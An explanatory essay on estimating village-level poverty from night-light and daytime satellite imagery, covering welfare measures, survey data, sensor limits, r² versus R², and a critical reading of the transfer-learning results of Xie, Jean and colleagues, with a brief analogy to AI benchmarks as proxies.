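# Predicting Poverty from Night Lights, and What It Shows about AI Benchmarks Used as Proxies

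## What is measured welfare, and why estimate it from satellite images?

Satellite-based poverty mapping uses images from orbit to estimate how well off people are, usually village by village, in countries where household surveys are rare. Researchers train a computer model on images of places that survey teams have visited, then apply it to places they haven't. In *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (2016), Jean, Burke and colleagues trained their model partly on night lights, which are satellite measurements of brightness after dark. These measurements cover the Earth's whole land surface, including places without good data on household welfare. AI developers do something comparable when they use a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, to judge how useful a system will be at real work. In both cases, people measure a proxy because the target,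 the thing they want to know about, is harder to measure.

Suppose a government has money for cash grants in 200 of its 5,000 villages and wants to reach the poorest. Its last national survey, done four years ago, covered 300 villages. If those were a random sample of the country's villages, only about 12 of the 200 poorest would be among them. The survey can provide a decent estimate of the poverty rate for the country, and perhaps for each province, but it can't rank all the villages. A map estimated from satellite images might be able to rank them, but testing how well it does so requires first deciding what "poorest" means and how to measure it.

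### Consumption and the poverty line

Economists who study poor countries usually measure a household's welfare by its consumption, meaning the goods and services it buys or uses up. Consumption remains the prevailing measure in many low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Living Standards Measurement Study* (LSMS), a household survey programme. It is difficult to measure, partly because surveys rely on people's memory. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) gives the example of India, where surveyors used to ask people about their consumption over the previous 30 days. The newer questionnaire asks about the previous 7 days for perishable items, 365 days for five rarely bought items and 30 days for the rest, and it produces higher totals.

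A poverty line turns consumption into a count. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, write the share of people who are poor, or headcount index, as

P₀ = (1/N) Σ I(yᵢ < z)

where N is the population, yᵢ is the consumption (or income) of person i, z is the line, and I equals 1 for anyone below the line and 0 for everyone else.

The World Bank's line for extreme poverty has been $3.00 per person per day since June 2025, when it replaced a line of $2.15. The $3.00 is in 2021 international dollars. Statisticians convert each currency into these at its purchasing power parity, the rate that evens out price differences between countries. The World Bank set the line by converting the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries, taking the median (Burkina Faso's, at $3.04) and rounding it to the nearest ten cents. In its September update, the World Bank (2026) estimated that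 824 million people, about one in ten, were below the line in 2024. Older research uses older lines, and Jean and colleagues used $1.90. The government in the example should probably use its own national line, as the World Bank recommends for programmes that target the poorest.

### The asset index

Many survey teams record what a household owns and what its house is like instead of asking about consumption. Analysts combine the answers into a single wealth score, called an asset index, and must decide how much weight to give each item, such as a television or a tin roof. Filmer and Pritchett used a statistical procedure to set the weights in *Estimating wealth effects without expenditure data*, a study of school enrolment in Indian states, and their method became the standard approach.

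The procedure is principal component analysis. Analysts first put every answer on the same scale. The first principal component is then the weighted sum of answers that varies most across households, when the squared weights must add up to one.

Take three assets: electricity, a television and a bicycle. Say that half of all households have each one, and score each asset +1 if a household has it and −1 if it doesn't, so that every asset has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let electricity and televisions have a correlation of 0.7, and let bicycles have a correlation of 0.2 with each of them. The correlation matrix is:

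| | Electricity | Television | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Television | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Bicycle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's leading eigenvector, the list of numbers that multiplying by the matrix enlarges the most without changing their proportions. In this example, the weights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying by the matrix makes each 1.8 times larger, so the index captures 1.8 of the three units of variance, or 60%. A household with electricity and a television but no bicycle scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A household with only a bicycle scores −1, and one with all three scores 1.67. Analysts usually rescale the index so that its standard deviation is 1.

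The weights depend only on which possessions tend to occur together, not on any measure of money or welfare. Attributing that pattern to wealth is an assumption, though usually a sensible one. The score also has no unit, so it can't be compared with $3.00 a day. It is easy to collect because a surveyor can see many of the items directly. Economists also think that possessions reflect a household's longer-run position better than a month's spending does, although the two measures overlap only in part.

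In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (2020), Yeh, Perez and colleagues built their index from the number of rooms, electricity, the quality of floors, water supply and toilets, and ownership of a phone, radio, television, car or motorbike. They calculated one set of weights for all 23 African countries, so the same possessions give the same score in every country.

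### Two survey programmes and their gaps

Most of the satellite research relies on two families of surveys. LSMS, which the World Bank runs with national statistical offices, records consumption. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) record assets but not consumption. DHS exists mainly to study health, and The DHS Program's *Wealth index* presents its asset score as a way to compare richer and poorer households where reliable income and spending data are lacking. DHS is a much larger source than LSMS. Yeh and colleagues had asset data from more than 500,000 DHS households in 19,669 locations, compared with about 9,000 LSMS households that they could follow over time.

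Even so, surveys are infrequent in much of Africa. Jean and colleagues counted the surveys that could support a national poverty estimate between 2000 and 2010 and found that 39 of 59 African countries had held fewer than two, including 14 that had held none. Over the same years, 20 countries had no DHS asset survey and another 19 had just one. Yeh and colleagues later found that at least four years pass between national surveys of consumption or assets in most African countries. At that rate, they calculated, a given household would be surveyed less than once every 1,000 years. A satellite gets a cloud-free image of the same household's location about once a week.

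National coverage has since improved somewhat. By September 2026 the World Bank had enough recent surveys to report poverty rates for every region through 2024. But it treats a region as covered if countries with a survey within three years hold more than half the region's population, and a country can count toward that threshold with no data on most of its villages.

The supply of new DHS data has become less secure. The United States was the programme's main funder until early 2025, when it cancelled a contract worth about $237 million that was due to run until 2029. The cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including work already in progress for 25 countries, according to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* to the UK Parliament (2026). The Gates Foundation then provided $39 million to last until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. This money keeps the archive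 open and pays to finish interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. Other donors and governments also fund some surveys, and by May 2026 the programme had 15 under way and had released six datasets in six months, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). Nobody has secured funding beyond 2028. Fewer surveys would make image-based estimates more attractive, but would also leave researchers with less data for training and checking their models.

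### Clusters and their moved coordinates

To match a survey with an image, researchers need to know where the households are, but the survey programmes deliberately publish only approximate locations. DHS teams sample by cluster, which is roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. A cluster typically contains 100 to 300 households, and the team interviews 20 to 30 of them. The public data give a single, slightly inaccurate location for the whole cluster.

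*Geographic Displacement Procedure and Georeferenced Data Release Policy* (Burgert, Colston and colleagues, 2013) describes how survey locations are moved to protect privacy, since the surveys cover sensitive subjects such as HIV status. A program moves each point a random distance in a random direction. Urban clusters move by up to 2 km and rural clusters by up to 5 km, except for a random 1% of rural clusters that can move by up to 10 km. Papers on satellite mapping often give the rural limit as 10 km, which makes the problem sound worse than it is, because the average shift is about 2.5 km in the countryside and 1 km in towns.

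Yeh and colleagues used images 6.72 km across, large enough to contain most villages despite the shift. Any cluster moved more than 4.75 km is certain to fall outside its image, which should happen to about one rural cluster in twenty because the shift distances are spread evenly. To estimate how much accuracy is lost, the team added further random shifts, measured the drop in accuracy, and extrapolated back to no shift. They concluded that displacement lowers their r² by about 0.07.

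### What r² and R² measure

Nearly every result in this field comes as an r² or an R², and the two are easy to confuse. r² is the squared correlation between predictions and measurements. It equals 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a sloping straight line, whichever line that is. R² compares the prediction errors with the spread of the measurements around their own average:

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

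It equals 1 only when every prediction is exactly right. Here is an invented case with five villages, in dollars per person per day:

| Village | Measured | Predicted | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| B | 2.00 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| C | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 4.00 | 4.50 | 0.25 |
| E | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Each prediction is $2.50 plus half the measured value, so r² is 1. The squared errors add up to 7.5 and the squared distances from the average of $3.00 add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 7.5/10, or 0.25. A government could use these predictions to pick out the two poorest villages, but if it counted the villages predicted to average less than $3.00, it would find none, when there are actually two. R² can even be negative. If every prediction were $2.00 above the measured value, r² would still be 1 but R² would be −1, which means the predictions would be less accurate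 than guessing the average for every village.

When someone fits a straight line by least squares and scores it on the same data, r² and R² are equal, which is probably why people confuse the names. Jean and colleagues call r² the "coefficient of determination", a term many statisticians reserve for R².

A model's score on its training data is little evidence that it can predict for other villages, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in that data. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and test only on what they held out. In fivefold cross-validation, they split the villages into five groups, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every group. Jean and colleagues tested their consumption estimates this way within each country. Yeh and colleagues also held out whole countries, which is harder and closer to predicting for a country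 with no survey. Scoring a prediction requires survey data from the held-out village, so nobody can run this test in places without surveys, where a map would be most useful.

### Three roles for one quantity

A quantity in this kind of work can be a model input, which is used to make the prediction, a training label, which the model is trained to predict, or a reference measure, which researchers use to score the predictions. People often call the reference measure "ground truth", although surveys have errors of their own.

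Night lights have played all three roles. Jean and colleagues used them as a training label, teaching a model to predict a place's brightness at night from a daytime image. They then fitted the model's learned image features to the survey data. Yeh and colleagues used night lights mainly as an input, alongside daytime images, with the asset index as the label. They also rebuilt Jean and colleagues' 2016 method for comparison and, using night lights as the reference measure, checked how well that model predicted them. The r² was 0.82 with ordinary colour images and 0.90 with all the bands that the Landsat satellites record.

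That 0.90 is a score for predicting night lights. Night lights follow wealth much more loosely, so anyone who read the score as the accuracy of a wealth map would be badly misled. Neither team presented it that way, and both scored their final estimates against household surveys, so a poor proxy in the training step would have lowered the published scores. Had the teams published only the night-light score, readers could not have told how accurate the maps were for welfare.

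## How closely do night lights follow welfare?

Economists used night lights to estimate economic output well before anyone trained an image model on them. The estimates are useful for whole countries with poor statistics but much weaker for poor villages, partly because of the instruments' limits and partly because many villages give off very little light.

### What the sensors record

The longest series of night-light data comes from the US Air Force's Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP). The Air Force wanted pictures of moonlit clouds, and the lights of towns were a by-product. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) explains that government scientists throw out nights with cloud, bright moonlight, late summer sunsets, aurora or forest fires. They then average the remaining nights in each year, about 39 for a typical location. Each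 grid square, roughly 1 km across, gets a whole number from 0 (dark) to 63 (brightest).

This scale loses information at both ends. Squares too bright for it are recorded as 63, which economists call top-coding or saturation, but that affects only 0.1% of squares and almost none in poor countries. False zeros, which are lit squares recorded as 0, matter more for measuring poverty. Hardly any squares have a value of 1 or 2, probably because the filters that remove background noise also remove faint lights. The same brightness can also get different values at different times, because the sensor's amplification changes and nobody records the setting.

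The DMSP images are blurrier than their grid suggests. Each reading collects light from 25 to 60 km² of ground, according to *Limits to Measuring Rural Economic Activity and Household Well-being from Space* (Gibson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The newer Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS) is much sharper and measures brightness in physical units. China has since launched even sharper instruments, including Luojia-01.

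| | DMSP | VIIRS | Luojia-01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data begin | 1992 | 2012 | 2018 |
| Usual local time | 8:30–10 pm | 1:30 am | 9:30 pm |
| Ground covered by one reading | 25–60 km² | 0.6 km² | 0.02 km² |
| Scale | 0 to 63 | nanowatts per cm² per steradian | 14-bit numbers |

VIIRS detects far more faint light than DMSP. Chen and Nordhaus (2015) found that DMSP had recorded no light in 72% of 600 thinly populated areas of Africa where VIIRS showed some. But VIIRS data can be blurry too. One of Gibson's co-authors walked out from the crossroads of Xiyang, a village in central China, taking photographs every kilometre. Three kilometres out, there were only crops and an unlit path. Both DMSP and a VIIRS product measured the brightness there at 67% of its value at the crossroads, while the newest Chinese sensors measured it at 7%.

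Some of the light has little to do with households. Oil producers burn off unwanted gas, and the flares are bright enough to see from orbit. In 2000 the parts of sub-Saharan Africa with gas flares held 1.5% of the population and produced 30.7% of the light, most of it in Nigeria. Henderson and colleagues removed these areas before comparing African regions. Including them would make oil fields look very prosperous.

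### Lights and national output

Henderson and colleagues began from the problem that many poor countries measure their gross domestic product (GDP) badly. They treated official statistics and night lights as two imperfect measures of the same thing:

z = y + ε_z

x = βy + ε_x

Here y is a country's true growth, z is its official growth, x is the growth in its lights, β is how strongly lights respond to income, and the two ε terms are errors. The important assumption is that the errors are unrelated, so that whatever leads a statistics office to miscount doesn't also affect the satellite reading. To predict growth from lights, they then fitted

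z = ψx + e

and got a ψ of about 0.3. If one country's lights grow by 10% more than another's, its GDP should grow by about 3% more. Across 113 low- and middle-income countries between 1992/93 and 2005/06, this line had an R² of 0.30.

The low ψ doesn't mean that lights respond too strongly to income. The team's estimate of β is 1.15, so lights and true income grow at nearly the same rate. But lights growth is noisy, and noise in a predictor pulls the fitted slope toward zero:

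ψ = (1/β) × β²σ_y² / (β²σ_y² + σ_x²)

where σ_y² is the variance of true growth and σ_x² is the variance of the error in lights. With their estimates of 0.054 and 0.128, the fraction on the right is about 0.36. In other words, only about a third of the variation in lights growth between these countries reflects income growth.

Night lights are a noisy measure of growth, but they improve estimates where official statistics are bad. The team's best estimate is a weighted average of official growth (z) and growth predicted from lights (ψx), λz + (1 − λ)ψx, with λ chosen to minimise the expected error. For the 30 countries with the worst statistics, the weights are 0.48 on official growth and 0.52 on lights. For the other 83, the weight on official growth is 0.85. In Burundi, official figures show the economy shrinking by 0.71% a year, lights suggest growth of 2.89%, and the combined estimate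 is growth of 1.13%.

I would not lean hard on the exact weights.

They depend on an assumption that 90% of the variation in official growth is real in the countries with better statistics. If the share were 100%, the weight on official growth in the 30 worst-measured countries would rise to 0.56, and if it were 60%, the weight would fall to 0.26. Nobody has a better measure of Burundi's growth to check the 1.13% against.

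Chen and Nordhaus (2011), in *The Value of Luminosity Data as a Proxy for Economic Statistics*, gave lights less weight than Henderson and colleagues did. They found that lights add very little in countries with good statistics but may help in those with the worst, especially after a war, when there is no recent census. The two teams also seem to disagree about what lights are best for, since Chen and Nordhaus found them more useful for estimating economic density than growth, while Henderson and colleagues preferred using them for growth rather than income levels. But economic density is output per unit of area, not income per person, and the difference matters in villages.

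### From countries to villages

Brightness reflects how much activity there is in a place, which depends on how rich people are and how many live there. Between 1992 and 2008, Bangladesh had an average DMSP value of 2.0 and Canada had 0.9. Canada's income per person was more than 30 times higher, but Bangladesh had 1,080 people per square kilometre and Canada had 3.

The same thing happens on a small scale. Suppose one square kilometre has 1,000 people living on $2 a day and another has 100 people living on $20. Both have a total of $2,000 a day, so if light follows the total, they look the same from orbit. Jean and colleagues gave this problem as a reason not to estimate consumption per person directly from lights. Dividing brightness by population would help, but it requires a good local population count, and some population maps are partly estimated from night lights. *From wealth to health*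 (2005) reported a close correlation between countries' lit area and their GDP, but suggested that population might account for much of it.

Jean and colleagues plotted brightness against consumption for survey clusters in four African countries. Near and below the poverty line, then $1.90 a day, brightness was very low and hardly varied with consumption. It rose with consumption only among better-off clusters. The gains that the team reported for its own model imply that lights alone had an r² of about 0.12 among clusters below twice the poverty line, and about 0.22 among those below three times the line. These values are low partly because r² tends to fall when the places being compared are more alike, but a government looking for its poorest villages has to make that kind of comparison.

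Huber and Mayoral (2024), in *Economic Development in Pixels*, divided sub-Saharan Africa into squares 10 km across and found that about 92% had no detectable light between 2006 and 2018. About half the population lived in those squares in 2018. Of the DHS locations in their data, 45% were dark. Consumption varied widely among these dark locations and overlapped a great deal with consumption in lit ones.

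If the same share of the 5,000 villages in the earlier example were dark, 2,250 of them would tie for last place. The government would have to pick its 200 from among them by lottery or by using other information.

Lights follow welfare better over the full range from villages to cities. *Nighttime lights as a proxy for human development at the local level* (Bruederle and Hodler, 2018) cites earlier evidence that lights predict the DHS wealth index well. Huber and Mayoral tested a straight-line prediction from lights, leaving out one survey at a time, and found a median r² of 0.39 across 85 surveys. Their reference measure was consumption estimated from household assets, so this is closer to a test against asset wealth than recorded spending. A more flexible model got 0.65 from lights alone. Much of this accuracy probably comes from distinguishing towns from countryside, which is useful for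 a national map but not for choosing between two unlit villages.

### Would a better sensor help?

Most of this evidence comes from DMSP and VIIRS, so the problem might lie with the instruments. Better instruments do help in some places. *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (Gibson, 2021) found that VIIRS had 80% more predictive power than DMSP for the GDP of 269 European regions.

Gibson and colleagues then compared three generations of sensors in rural China, using official data on 1,460 counties and a 2017 census of every household in 265 townships with a median area of 74 km². Predictions of income, poverty and electrification were about equally good with each sensor. If blur were the main problem, Luojia-01 should have predicted clearly better than DMSP in areas as small as these townships. At county level, lights alone never explained more than 14% of the variation in poverty status.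 When the team added other variables to a machine-learning model, elevation and temperature were more informative than lights.

Population density made much more difference than the sensor. The team split the townships at the median density and averaged the adjusted R² across sensors (adjusted R² includes a small penalty for each extra variable):

| Predicted outcome | Sparse townships | Dense townships |
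|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Poverty rate | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Electrification rate | 0.12 | 0.43 |

These figures overstate how well lights alone predict poverty, because the models also used climate, elevation and land cover, and the team tested them on the same townships it had fitted them to. Gibson and colleagues conclude that farming and scattered homes produce too little light for any sensor to measure welfare well. That seems likely, though the poverty rates may be part of the problem. They come from an official list of poor households that is based on housing, health and education as well as income, and that excludes people with certain jobs or property. Lights could follow income reasonably well and still predict these rates poorly. However, a smaller test in Bazhou, in Hebei province, supports Gibson and colleagues' conclusion. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found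 that household well-being there was only weakly related to village brightness, even with a Chinese satellite that takes night images at 10 m resolution.

### Replacing lights with estimated consumption

Many economists have nonetheless used lights as a proxy for local welfare. Huber and Mayoral re-examined two well-known papers by Michalopoulos and Papaioannou to see whether using lights had affected the results. The 2013 paper concluded that African regions are more developed today where ethnic groups had centralised political institutions before colonial rule. The 2014 paper compared members of the same ethnic group on either side of a national border and found no clear benefit from living in the country with better rule of law or less corruption.

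To replace the lights, Huber and Mayoral first converted DHS asset scores into dollars of consumption, using each country's average consumption and inequality. They trained a model to predict the result from lights, population, climate, distance to roads and other data, and applied it to every square. The predictions were too high for poor places and too low for rich ones, so they stretched them to remove this pattern. Then they reran the original regressions. Here are the estimates for the same places with the full set of controls, with standard errors in brackets:

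| | Effect on whether a square is lit | Effect on log consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised ethnic institutions | 0.017 (0.006) | −0.015 (0.018) |
| Rule of law | 0.037 (0.020) | 0.164 (0.072) |
| Control of corruption | 0.054 (0.030) | 0.259 (0.087) |

The effect of ethnic institutions disappears, and the effects of national institutions become statistically clear. Huber and Mayoral call this a reversal, which is a bit strong for national institutions. Their data leave out five North African countries, and without those countries there was already weak evidence in the lights data of a benefit from national institutions.

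Their explanation is that the errors in lights aren't random. If u is the error in the welfare measure and x is the institution under study, then in a simple regression

estimated effect − true effect = cov(x, u) / var(x)

Random errors would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. But crowded places are more likely to be lit at any given level of consumption, and groups with centralised institutions tended to live in more crowded places, so lights would make those groups look better off than they are. If national institutions raise consumption in places that stay dark, lights would understate their effect.

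This account is plausible, but the new measure could be biased too. Stretching the predictions makes their errors unrelated to consumption, but the formula requires them to be unrelated to the institution. The training label also uses national average consumption, so some of the jump at a border may be the gap between two national averages. Comparing what surveyed households own on either side of a border would avoid both problems, but there are far fewer surveyed villages than squares on the map.

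## How does a model learn about welfare from night lights?

Many poor villages are dark at night, but by day a satellite can photograph their roads, fields and roofs. Too few villages have been surveyed to train an image model directly to predict household consumption from these photographs. Such models usually learn from very large collections of labelled pictures, while a typical household survey covers a few hundred to a few thousand clusters, according to *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (Burke, Driscoll and colleagues, 2020). The survey labels are also noisy, because each cluster's average comes from a small sample of households and its published location is slightly wrong.

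A group at Stanford University got around the shortage with transfer learning, which means training a model on one task and reusing what it learned on another. Xie, Jean and colleagues (2015), in *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping*, arranged three tasks in a chain, starting with the one that had the most data:

| Task | Input | Label | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
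| Recognise objects | Ordinary photographs | One of 1,000 categories | About 1.2 million training images |
| Predict brightness at night | Daytime satellite images | One of three brightness classes | 150,000 training images |
| Predict poverty in Uganda | Daytime satellite images | Whether most surveyed households are poor | 643 groups of households |

Jean and colleagues then used the same method to predict consumption and asset wealth in five countries. Some newer models skip the brightness task. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Lobell (2026) trains one such model, Tempov, on three million pairs of unlabelled satellite images and then adapts it to survey data.

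### Starting from ordinary photographs

The photographs come from ImageNet, a public collection that researchers use to train models for tasks such as telling a hamster from a weasel. The model is a convolutional neural network. It processes an image by sliding filters, which are small grids of numbers, across it. At each position, the network multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results.

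Take a filter with three rows, each reading −1, 0, 1. Over a bare field where every pixel has a value of 10, the sum is 0. Where the field meets a brighter road on its right, with pixels of 50, the sum is 3 × (50 − 10) = 120. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges. A whole layer of the network computes

g = p(f(W ∗ x + b))

where x is the layer's input, W is its set of filters, ∗ is the sliding multiplication and b is a constant for each filter. The function f usually sets negative values to zero, and p summarises neighbouring values. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so later filters can respond to combinations of edges, such as a street grid. Nobody chooses the numbers in the filters. Training changes them a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces the network's errors.

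Xie and colleagues started with VGG F, an eight-layer network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. Its filters for edges and corners are useful for almost any picture, so the team didn't need to train them from scratch. But ImageNet photographs usually show objects from the side, and a village looks very different from above, so they trained the network further on satellite images.

### Retraining on three classes of brightness

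Xie and colleagues downloaded more than 330,000 daytime images from Google's map service, taken at random places near DHS survey locations in Africa. Each image covers about one square kilometre with 400 × 400 pixels, or roughly 2.5 metres per pixel. They labelled each image with the DMSP brightness of the same area, from 0 to 63. The lights dated from 2013 and the images from 2015, and the team assumed that little had changed in between.

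Because 58% of these labels were zero, a network could have been right more than half the time by always answering "dark", without learning anything useful from the images. The team therefore used bright images more often and dark ones less often, until the rarest brightness value appeared at least half as often as the most common one.

They also switched from predicting exact brightness values to predicting one of three brightness classes, because places with similar brightness are hard to tell apart in daytime images. They sorted the values into classes with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a set of values as a sum of bell curves. After balancing the classes, they had 150,000 images for training and 8,000 for checking the results.

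VGG F takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and cropping a satellite image to that size discards 68% of it. The team rebuilt the last layers so that the network could process four overlapping parts of the full image and average the results. This version classified 71.7% of the validation images correctly, compared with 70.0% for the version that used cropped images. Random guessing would get about 33%.

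Just before the network assigns an image to a brightness class, it reduces the image to 4,096 numbers, called a feature vector. The network's accuracy on the brightness task was 71.7%, but the team's goal was to make those numbers useful for predicting poverty, not to predict brightness as accurately as possible.

To find out what the network had learned to detect, the researchers looked at the 25 images that produced the strongest response from each filter in a middle layer. Some filters responded to towns, some to roads and some to farmland. One responded to water, plains and forest alike, presumably because all three are dark at night. The brightness training included no labels for roads or fields. These images make it plausible that the features are relevant to welfare, but they don't show how much any one filter contributes to a poverty estimate.

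### Fitting the features to household surveys

The researchers then froze the network, so its filters no longer changed. For each group of households in Uganda, they ran about 100 images through it and averaged the feature vectors. The images covered a 10 km by 10 km square around the group's published location. The wide square allows for the deliberate errors in survey locations, but it also mixes the village with its surroundings. Jean and colleagues did the same for most of the countries they studied, but used about 25 evenly spaced images per group in Nigeria and Tanzania.

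Each cluster now has 4,096 numbers from the images and one number from the survey. An ordinary regression would have more weights to choose than clusters to learn from, so it would overfit badly. Jean and colleagues used ridge regression, which discourages large weights. The documentation for the software library that they used, scikit-learn's *Ridge*, gives the quantity to minimise, which for clusters i and features j is

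Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ · w)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the surveyed value for cluster i, xᵢ is its average feature vector, and w is the list of weights. The first sum is the prediction error, the second is the penalty, and α sets how much the penalty counts.

With a single feature, and with x and y measured from their averages, the solution is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + α)

If Σxy is 50 and Σx² is 100, the weight is 0.5 with no penalty, 0.4 when α is 25 and 0.25 when α is 100. A larger α makes the model less sensitive to chance patterns but also pulls every prediction toward the average, so the poorest villages tend to look less poor than they are. Researchers usually choose α by testing several values on data not used to fit the model.

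Night lights play no part in this last step. The prediction for a cluster is

ŷ = w · φ(images)

where φ is the frozen network, trained on brightness, and w is the set of weights, fitted to surveyed consumption or assets. The lights influence which features are available, and the survey data determine how the model uses them.

Suppose one feature responds to tightly packed housing. Such housing gives off a lot of light, so detecting it helps a network predict brightness. If people in packed housing are poorer than the other features predict, the regression can give this feature a negative weight. The model can then predict low welfare for a crowded slum even though the slum is bright.

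The regression can't restore information that the network has discarded, however. If a village with mud roofs and a village with metal roofs produce the same 4,096 numbers, the regression will predict the same welfare for both, whatever its weights. A bad training label would hurt the predictions by leading the network to discard differences like this.

### The Uganda test

Xie and colleagues first tested whether the method could predict if most of the surveyed households in a place were below the poverty line. Their data came from a 2011–12 LSMS survey of 2,716 Ugandan households in 643 groups. With only about four households per group, the answers are a rough guide to each place. If half the households in a village are poor, the village's label depends largely on which four the surveyors happened to visit.

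For this test the team used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes, in place of ridge regression. It also used a different penalty, on the absolute size of the weights, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. They fitted the same kind of classifier to five sets of information and scored each on held-out groups:

| Information used | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
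|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night lights | 0.526 | 0.298 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Features from ImageNet training only | 0.686 | 0.340 | 0.492 | 0.690 |
| ImageNet features and night lights | 0.683 | 0.338 | 0.506 | 0.700 |
| Features after retraining on lights (transfer) | 0.716 | 0.394 | 0.658 | 0.761 |
| Selected survey answers | 0.754 | 0.450 | 0.722 | 0.776 |

Accuracy is the share of all groups that the model classifies correctly. Precision is the share of groups the model classifies as poor that really are poor, and recall is the share of poor groups that the model classifies as poor. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model ranks the groups.

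The accuracy column is misleading on its own, because most of the groups weren't poor. The table doesn't give the share that were, but the other figures imply it. Write π for the share of groups that are poor, r for recall, p for precision and A for accuracy. The model makes two kinds of error. It misses π(1 − r) of all groups, which are poor but classified as not poor, and it wrongly classifies πr(1/p − 1) as poor. Together these must add up to 1 − A, so

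π = (1 − A) / (1 − 2r + r/p)

For the transfer model, the share of groups that were poor is 0.284 / (1 − 1.316 + 1.670), or 0.21. The other four rows give between 0.21 and 0.215, so about 135 of the 643 groups were poor.

Answering "not poor" for every group would therefore give an accuracy of about 79%, higher than that of any model in the table, without finding a single poor group. This is why Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, warn against using accuracy when the rarer class is the one that matters.

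AUC avoids the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poor group gets a higher poverty score than a randomly chosen group that isn't poor, with ties counting as half. Say that two poor villages have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three better-off villages have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The poor village has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC doesn't depend on the score cutoff used to classify a village as poor. Giving every village the same score produces an AUC of 0.5, however rare poverty is.

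Retraining on night lights raised the AUC from 0.690 to 0.761. The transfer model also beat a model using night lights directly by 0.042, but this lead is less certain than it looks. With 135 poor groups, a standard approximation gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.025. The comparison is somewhat more precise than those errors imply because both models were tested on the same groups, but the table doesn't include standard errors for the differences.

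Xie and colleagues describe their method as approaching the performance of survey data. But the survey model, which scored 0.776, used only climate data and the survey answers that a satellite might plausibly detect, including roof material, the number of rooms and distances to infrastructure. So the transfer model came close to what those limited data can predict, which is a much weaker result than coming close to a survey of consumption.

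### What the lights model did with dark places

The night-lights model found 91% of the poor groups, the best recall in the table, but most of the groups it classified as poor were not poor. Xie and colleagues traced these errors to places with an average brightness of zero. The model classified nearly all of them as poor, but only 51% were. Among places with some light, 6% were poor.

The transfer model classified 52% of the dark groups as poor, which the team presented as closer to the truth. The total is closer, but classifying each dark group by coin toss would also give about 50%. The model's precision or AUC within the dark groups alone would show whether it could distinguish poor villages from the rest.

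The bigger puzzle is that these percentages imply that the simplest rule, which classifies every dark group as poor and every lit group as not poor, would have a higher AUC than any model in the table, including the one that used survey answers. If 51% of dark groups, 6% of lit groups and 21% of all groups were poor, then about a third of all groups must have been dark. The rule would then find about 81% of the poor groups, with a precision of 51%, an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of about 0.80.

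The lights model had average brightness among its inputs, so it should have been able to do about as well as this rule. Perhaps the team's classifier made poor use of the lights, or perhaps the percentages and the scores cover different sets of groups. If the classifier was the problem, the Uganda test understates how well night lights predict poverty and isn't good evidence that the transfer model predicts it better.

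Other work also suggests that how well night lights predict wealth depends a lot on how researchers use them. *Poverty Prediction with Public Landsat 7 Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning* (2017) reports an r² of 0.66 for asset wealth from a flexible model that used only one brightness value per location. Any claim that images predict wealth better than night lights therefore needs a careful comparison between the two.

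### Results for consumption and assets

The following year, Jean and colleagues covered more countries and predicted amounts of consumption and wealth instead of a yes-or-no label. They fitted a separate ridge regression in each country and tested it on held-out clusters. The predictions explained 37–55% of the variation in average consumption in Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda and Malawi, and 55–75% of the variation in the asset index in those four countries and Rwanda. Models fitted to all the countries together explained 44–59%.

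The 75% was for Rwanda, where an earlier team had used mobile phone records to estimate the same asset measure and got 62%. Phone companies own the records, so a government would have to negotiate for access, while anyone could obtain the images and lights. Jean and colleagues also used an older survey to predict a recent one, and their image model did as well or better.

As with night lights, part of this accuracy probably comes from telling towns from countryside. To look more closely at poorer places, the team repeated the test on clusters below certain levels of consumption. They compared the image model with night lights 100 times, dividing the clusters differently each time. These are the results for consumption with all four countries combined:

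| Clusters included | Average gain in r² over lights | Trials in which the image model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Below the poverty line ($1.90 a day) | 0.04 | 81.3% |
| Below twice the line | 0.10 | 98.5% |
| Below three times the line | 0.12 | 99.5% |

Every trial used the same surveyed clusters, so the 99.5% in the last column shows that the result hardly depends on how the team split the data. The column's figures aren't confidence levels, and they don't estimate how often the image model would win with a new survey.

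Among places averaging less than twice the poverty line, or $3.80 a day, the image model's r² was about 0.22, which is 0.10  	higher than that of night lights, an 81% increase. Below three times the line, it was about 0.34. An r² of 0.22 still leaves almost four-fifths of the variation unexplained. For a government trying to choose 200 poor villages from 5,000, the r² of 0.22 is more relevant than the 37–55% for whole countries.

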